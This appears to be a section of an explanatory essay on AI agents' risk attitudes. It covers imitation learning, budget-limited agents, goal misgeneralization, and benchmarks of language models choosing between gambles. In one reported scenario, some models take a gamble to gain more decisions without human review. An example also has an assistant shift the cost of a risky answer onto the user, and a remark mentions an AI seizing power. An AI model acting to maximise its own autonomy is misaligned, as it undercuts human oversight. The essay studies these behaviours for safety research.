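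Russo proves that exact imitation never lowers the success rate, and that the relative improvement in a single decision equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of $Q$ to its mean. Here that is (0.1/0.9)², or 1.2%. The same number measures how far the policy has moved, so a designer who sees that the policy hardly changed can tell that imitation achieved little. Repeating the process helps, and after ten rounds of collecting and copying, the agent in this example takes the road only about 10% of the time.

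On this account, imitation also worked as intended in the opening example. Copying the episodes that returned 10 raised the chance of returning 10 from 5% to 10%. The error was in the curve, because the criterion gave no credit for a guaranteed return of 5.

Russo describes a criterion that preserves the average. The designer rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. Returns of −10, 5 and 10 become 0, 0.75 and 1, so the safe action succeeds 75% of the time and the gamble 10%. After one round of copying the successful episodes, the agent plays safe 88% of the time and its mean return rises from −1.5 to about 3.5. If the designer instead used a rescaled nonlinear payoff as the probability, the same method would train the agent to pursue that payoff, so designers who write the true payoff into the reward can also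 use imitation.

Developers more often count every return above a threshold as a success. Russo gives the resulting improvement in average return, relative to the improvement from the faithful labels, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}} \times \text{correlation}.$$

$I$ is the squared ratio described above, $\tilde I$ is the same ratio for the threshold criterion, and the correlation is between the actions' scores under the two criteria. A threshold can speed up learning by separating good actions from bad ones more sharply, but it does harm if the actions that pass it most often have low average reward.

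Russo illustrates this with 100 actions. One has returns close to its average of 0.9, and the others average 0.5 but usually return close to 0 or 1. If the agent starts by choosing at random, one round with faithful labels raises the best action's share from 1% to 1.8%. With Russo's distributions, a threshold of 0.8 would raise it to about 3%, but a threshold of 0.99 would lower it to about 0.2%, because the volatile actions reach 0.99 more often than the best action does. So an agent that imitates only the very best episodes can become risk-seeking even though its designer compares policies by their averages.

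Many developers fine-tune language models on the models' own most successful answers. A copied answer is as good as the original when the model only writes text, because each new word is added to the previous ones with no luck from the environment. This may not hold when the model deals with unpredictable users or tools, because the outcome then depends partly on luck. Russo's guarantee also covers only exact imitation, and a model trained on limited data may do worse.

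### An agent that stops when its budget runs out

A method that does maximise the average can still produce an agent that isn't risk-neutral, if running out of resources ends the episode. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model such an agent as a survival bandit. (A bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random rewards.) The agent has a budget $b_t$, which changes with each reward $R_t$:

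$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \max(-b_{t-1},\, R_t).$$

The agent stops when the budget reaches zero. It can never lose more than it has, so it maximises the expected sum of the clipped rewards $\max(-b_{t-1}, R_t)$.

In their example, an AI assistant's budget is the goodwill it has built up with a user. Asking for more detail always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With a budget of 10 and one reply left, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the three options are worth 1, 8 and 9 to it. It therefore gives the very detailed answer, and the user bears the full loss if that goes wrong.

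With many replies left, the same low budget makes the assistant cautious, because losing the user would cost it all its future rewards. Let $\beta$ be how much more likely the safest action is than any other to keep the agent going for another step, and $\varepsilon$ the most immediate reward it gives up by choosing that action. If $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest expected future rewards across the budgets it might have, the agent chooses the safest action at low budgets whenever

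$$\beta \geq \frac{\varepsilon + v_{\max} - v_{\min}}{v_{\max}}.$$

A longer horizon raises $v_{\max}$, so a smaller safety advantage is enough if the gap between $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ grows more slowly than $v_{\max}$ does. This is plausible if the agent can build up its budget safely, as the assistant can by asking for more detail.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove that with a small enough budget near the end, the agent picks the action with the largest expected gains and ignores the losses. They call this risk-seeking, although the term usually means something else. With a large enough budget, the agent maximises average reward.

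A second example shows how much this can cost the principal, the person the agent acts for. The agent starts with $1 and plays three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. If the agent starts with the golden coin and then plays optimally, its expected payoff is $6.88, compared with $6.50 if it starts with the silver coin. If the principal has to pay any debt left when the agent stops, the golden-coin plan is worth $1.25 to the principal, while choosing silver three times is worth $4.

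A larger penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help, because the agent already expects to lose everything it has. The designer can instead reward the outcomes of an action that never leads to the worst outcome. In the assistant example, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction would make the assistant ask for more detail. But asking is worth 1 to the user, while a moderate answer would be worth 7 on average. The designer can't favour the moderate answer by rewarding satisfaction, because the very detailed answer leads to satisfaction more often.

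Jarne Ornia and colleagues' other remedy is a longer planning horizon, which makes the agent value its survival more but can make it too cautious when its budget is low. If a simulator can record the unpaid loss, subtracting all of it from the final reward seems better because that removes the clipping.

Calculating a risk measure from clipped rewards can make the problem worse. After clipping, the moderate answer averages −10 over the worst 10% of cases and the very detailed answer averages 0, so the very detailed answer has the better conditional value at risk (CVaR). With full losses, the averages are −20 and −45, so the moderate answer has the better CVaR.

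### Rare situations that barely affect the average

Training usually stops short of the best possible average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a small shortfall can leave an agent with behaviour that fails outside training. In one of the paper's environments, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes, a mouse that always runs to that corner falls short of the best average by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average can therefore produce this mouse, which will usually fail in a set of mazes where the cheese is rarely in that corner. The reward is correct, and an agent that maximised its average exactly would also find the cheese in the rare training mazes where it is somewhere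 else.

They compare this with minimax regret, which aims to minimize the agent's largest regret across all mazes. Regret in a maze is the best achievable expected return there minus the agent's own. If the agent can see which maze it is in, the ideal policy has no regret in any maze, so a policy within 0.001 of this ideal has a regret of at most 0.001 in every maze, however rare.

In practice, a second program searches for mazes in which the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on those mazes more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the agent may learn to look for the dish. In the third, the agent collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training mazes, so the agent may learn to collect more keys than it needs.

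Ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes worked in the corner and key environments only when about 10% of the mazes distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough. Every regret-based method worked at 1% in the corner environment. The strongest of these methods, which also altered existing mazes to produce similar ones, worked in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

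That version used the best achievable return in each maze, which designers rarely know. When it instead used the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze, it did worse than ordinary training in the key environment. The agent seldom did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so its regret appeared small and the search neglected those mazes.

Minimax regret also differs from caution about bad outcomes. A method that maximised the worst return could focus training on mazes where no agent can reach the cheese, whereas regret in those mazes is zero. Within each situation, regret is still calculated from the average return, so an agent penalised per minute would choose the road over the slow train, whatever the deadline.

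The method also needs the reward to be correct in the rare situations, but designers who want to limit optimisation expect it to be wrong there. Forethought's proposal faces the original problem too, because an AI could score almost perfectly on small gambles regardless of what it would do if it had a rare chance to seize power.

### How language models choose between gambles

Language models go through several kinds of training, so researchers have to measure their attitudes to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* had models choose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens (here a made-up currency) and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. A risk-neutral model switches to the sure amount at about 9.5 on the study's scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

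The study suggests that newer models increasingly calculate expected values and choose the larger. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could see all the options together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. Calculating expected values would also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave nearly the same answers under dozens of rewordings. Claude Opus 5 was less stable, and its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately.

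Choices that were stable across wordings changed when the stakes were larger. In another test, a gamble paid 50% more or 50% less than its average, with equal probability. The table shows roughly what share of that average each model gave up for a guaranteed payoff.

| Model | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
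| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | under 4% either way | under 4% either way |

None of these models follows the exponential utility curve that Forethought recommends. An agent with that curve would give up about 48% at $1,000 if it gave up 5% at $10. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would give up about 13% at any stake. The models' caution grows slowly over a millionfold range of stakes, so a test with small sums is weak evidence of how they would handle large ones.

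For some models, the switching point also depended on who owned the tokens. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 when the tokens were its own and at 7.76 when they belonged to a person. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in both cases.

In realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to risk-neutral, while Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen. One scenario gave a teachers' pension fund a choice between a certain return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average return but wrote that the fund should maximise its chance of meeting its obligations. The question had not stated this threshold payoff. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, but a risk-neutral answer could have been wrong here.

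In another scenario, an AI could choose between the right to make 34 of every 100 decisions without human review and an even chance of 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. Claude Opus 5 turned the gamble down even when the certain option was only 14, and wrote that its own autonomy wasn't something to maximise. If the designer agrees, the other two models calculated the average correctly but maximised the wrong quantity.

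Other studies disagree about whether language models are risk-neutral, perhaps partly because the models differ in how much they can reason before answering. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single token, and all twelve were risk-averse. The models ranked investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed when the options were reordered or a clearly worse one was added. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on three basic pairs of gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximiser of expected payoff, compared with below 0.5 for leading conversational models.

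Ge and colleagues also compared open models that differ mainly in their later training. Versions trained for mathematical reasoning were consistently closer to the perfect maximiser. In the Olmo models, whose intermediate versions are public, reinforcement learning had no systematic effect. Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference arises earlier, when the models learn to imitate worked examples. If so, these models may be risk-neutral because they learned to calculate averages, and training on average reward may have contributed little.

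Jarne Ornia and colleagues found similar evidence when they gave five models the three-round coin game. Three reasoning models chose the golden coin when told to think for as long as they needed, but the silver coin when told to think as little as possible. The other two models, which had no special reasoning training, chose silver. The test was too small for statistical analysis, but it suggests that a cautious choice can come from a failure to work out the consequences.

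Developers can also change these attitudes directly. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that instructions alone could shift the risk preferences of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. These results are encouraging for Forethought's proposal, but an attitude that a prompt can shift is a weak safeguard if someone other than the developer writes the prompt.

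### Separating the objective from the learning method

Researchers could separate the effect of the objective from that of the learning method by training copies of one model on the same task with every combination of several objectives and several methods. The objectives could be average return, the chance of passing a threshold, and an exponential utility. Russo's analysis suggests a way to vary the method while keeping the success criterion the same. If the agent takes one small learning step on its successful episodes and then collects new ones, the update points in the same direction as that of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Taking many steps before collecting new episodes changes the method.

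A test for risk neutrality should offer gambles with equal averages and different spreads. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) used this design in an investment game where three risky options each lost 10% of the stake on average. An agent that cares only about the average has no reason to prefer one of the three, so a consistent preference must come from something else. The training method is responsible if agents trained on the average by different methods prefer different spreads, while the objective is responsible if agents' preferences differ only when their objectives do.

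The task should also be small enough that researchers can calculate the best policy for each objective exactly. They could then see whether an agent's preference fades as training approaches that policy, which would mean the agent had stopped learning too soon. Running the same comparison with and without a budget that can end the episode would show how much of the preference comes from the environment.
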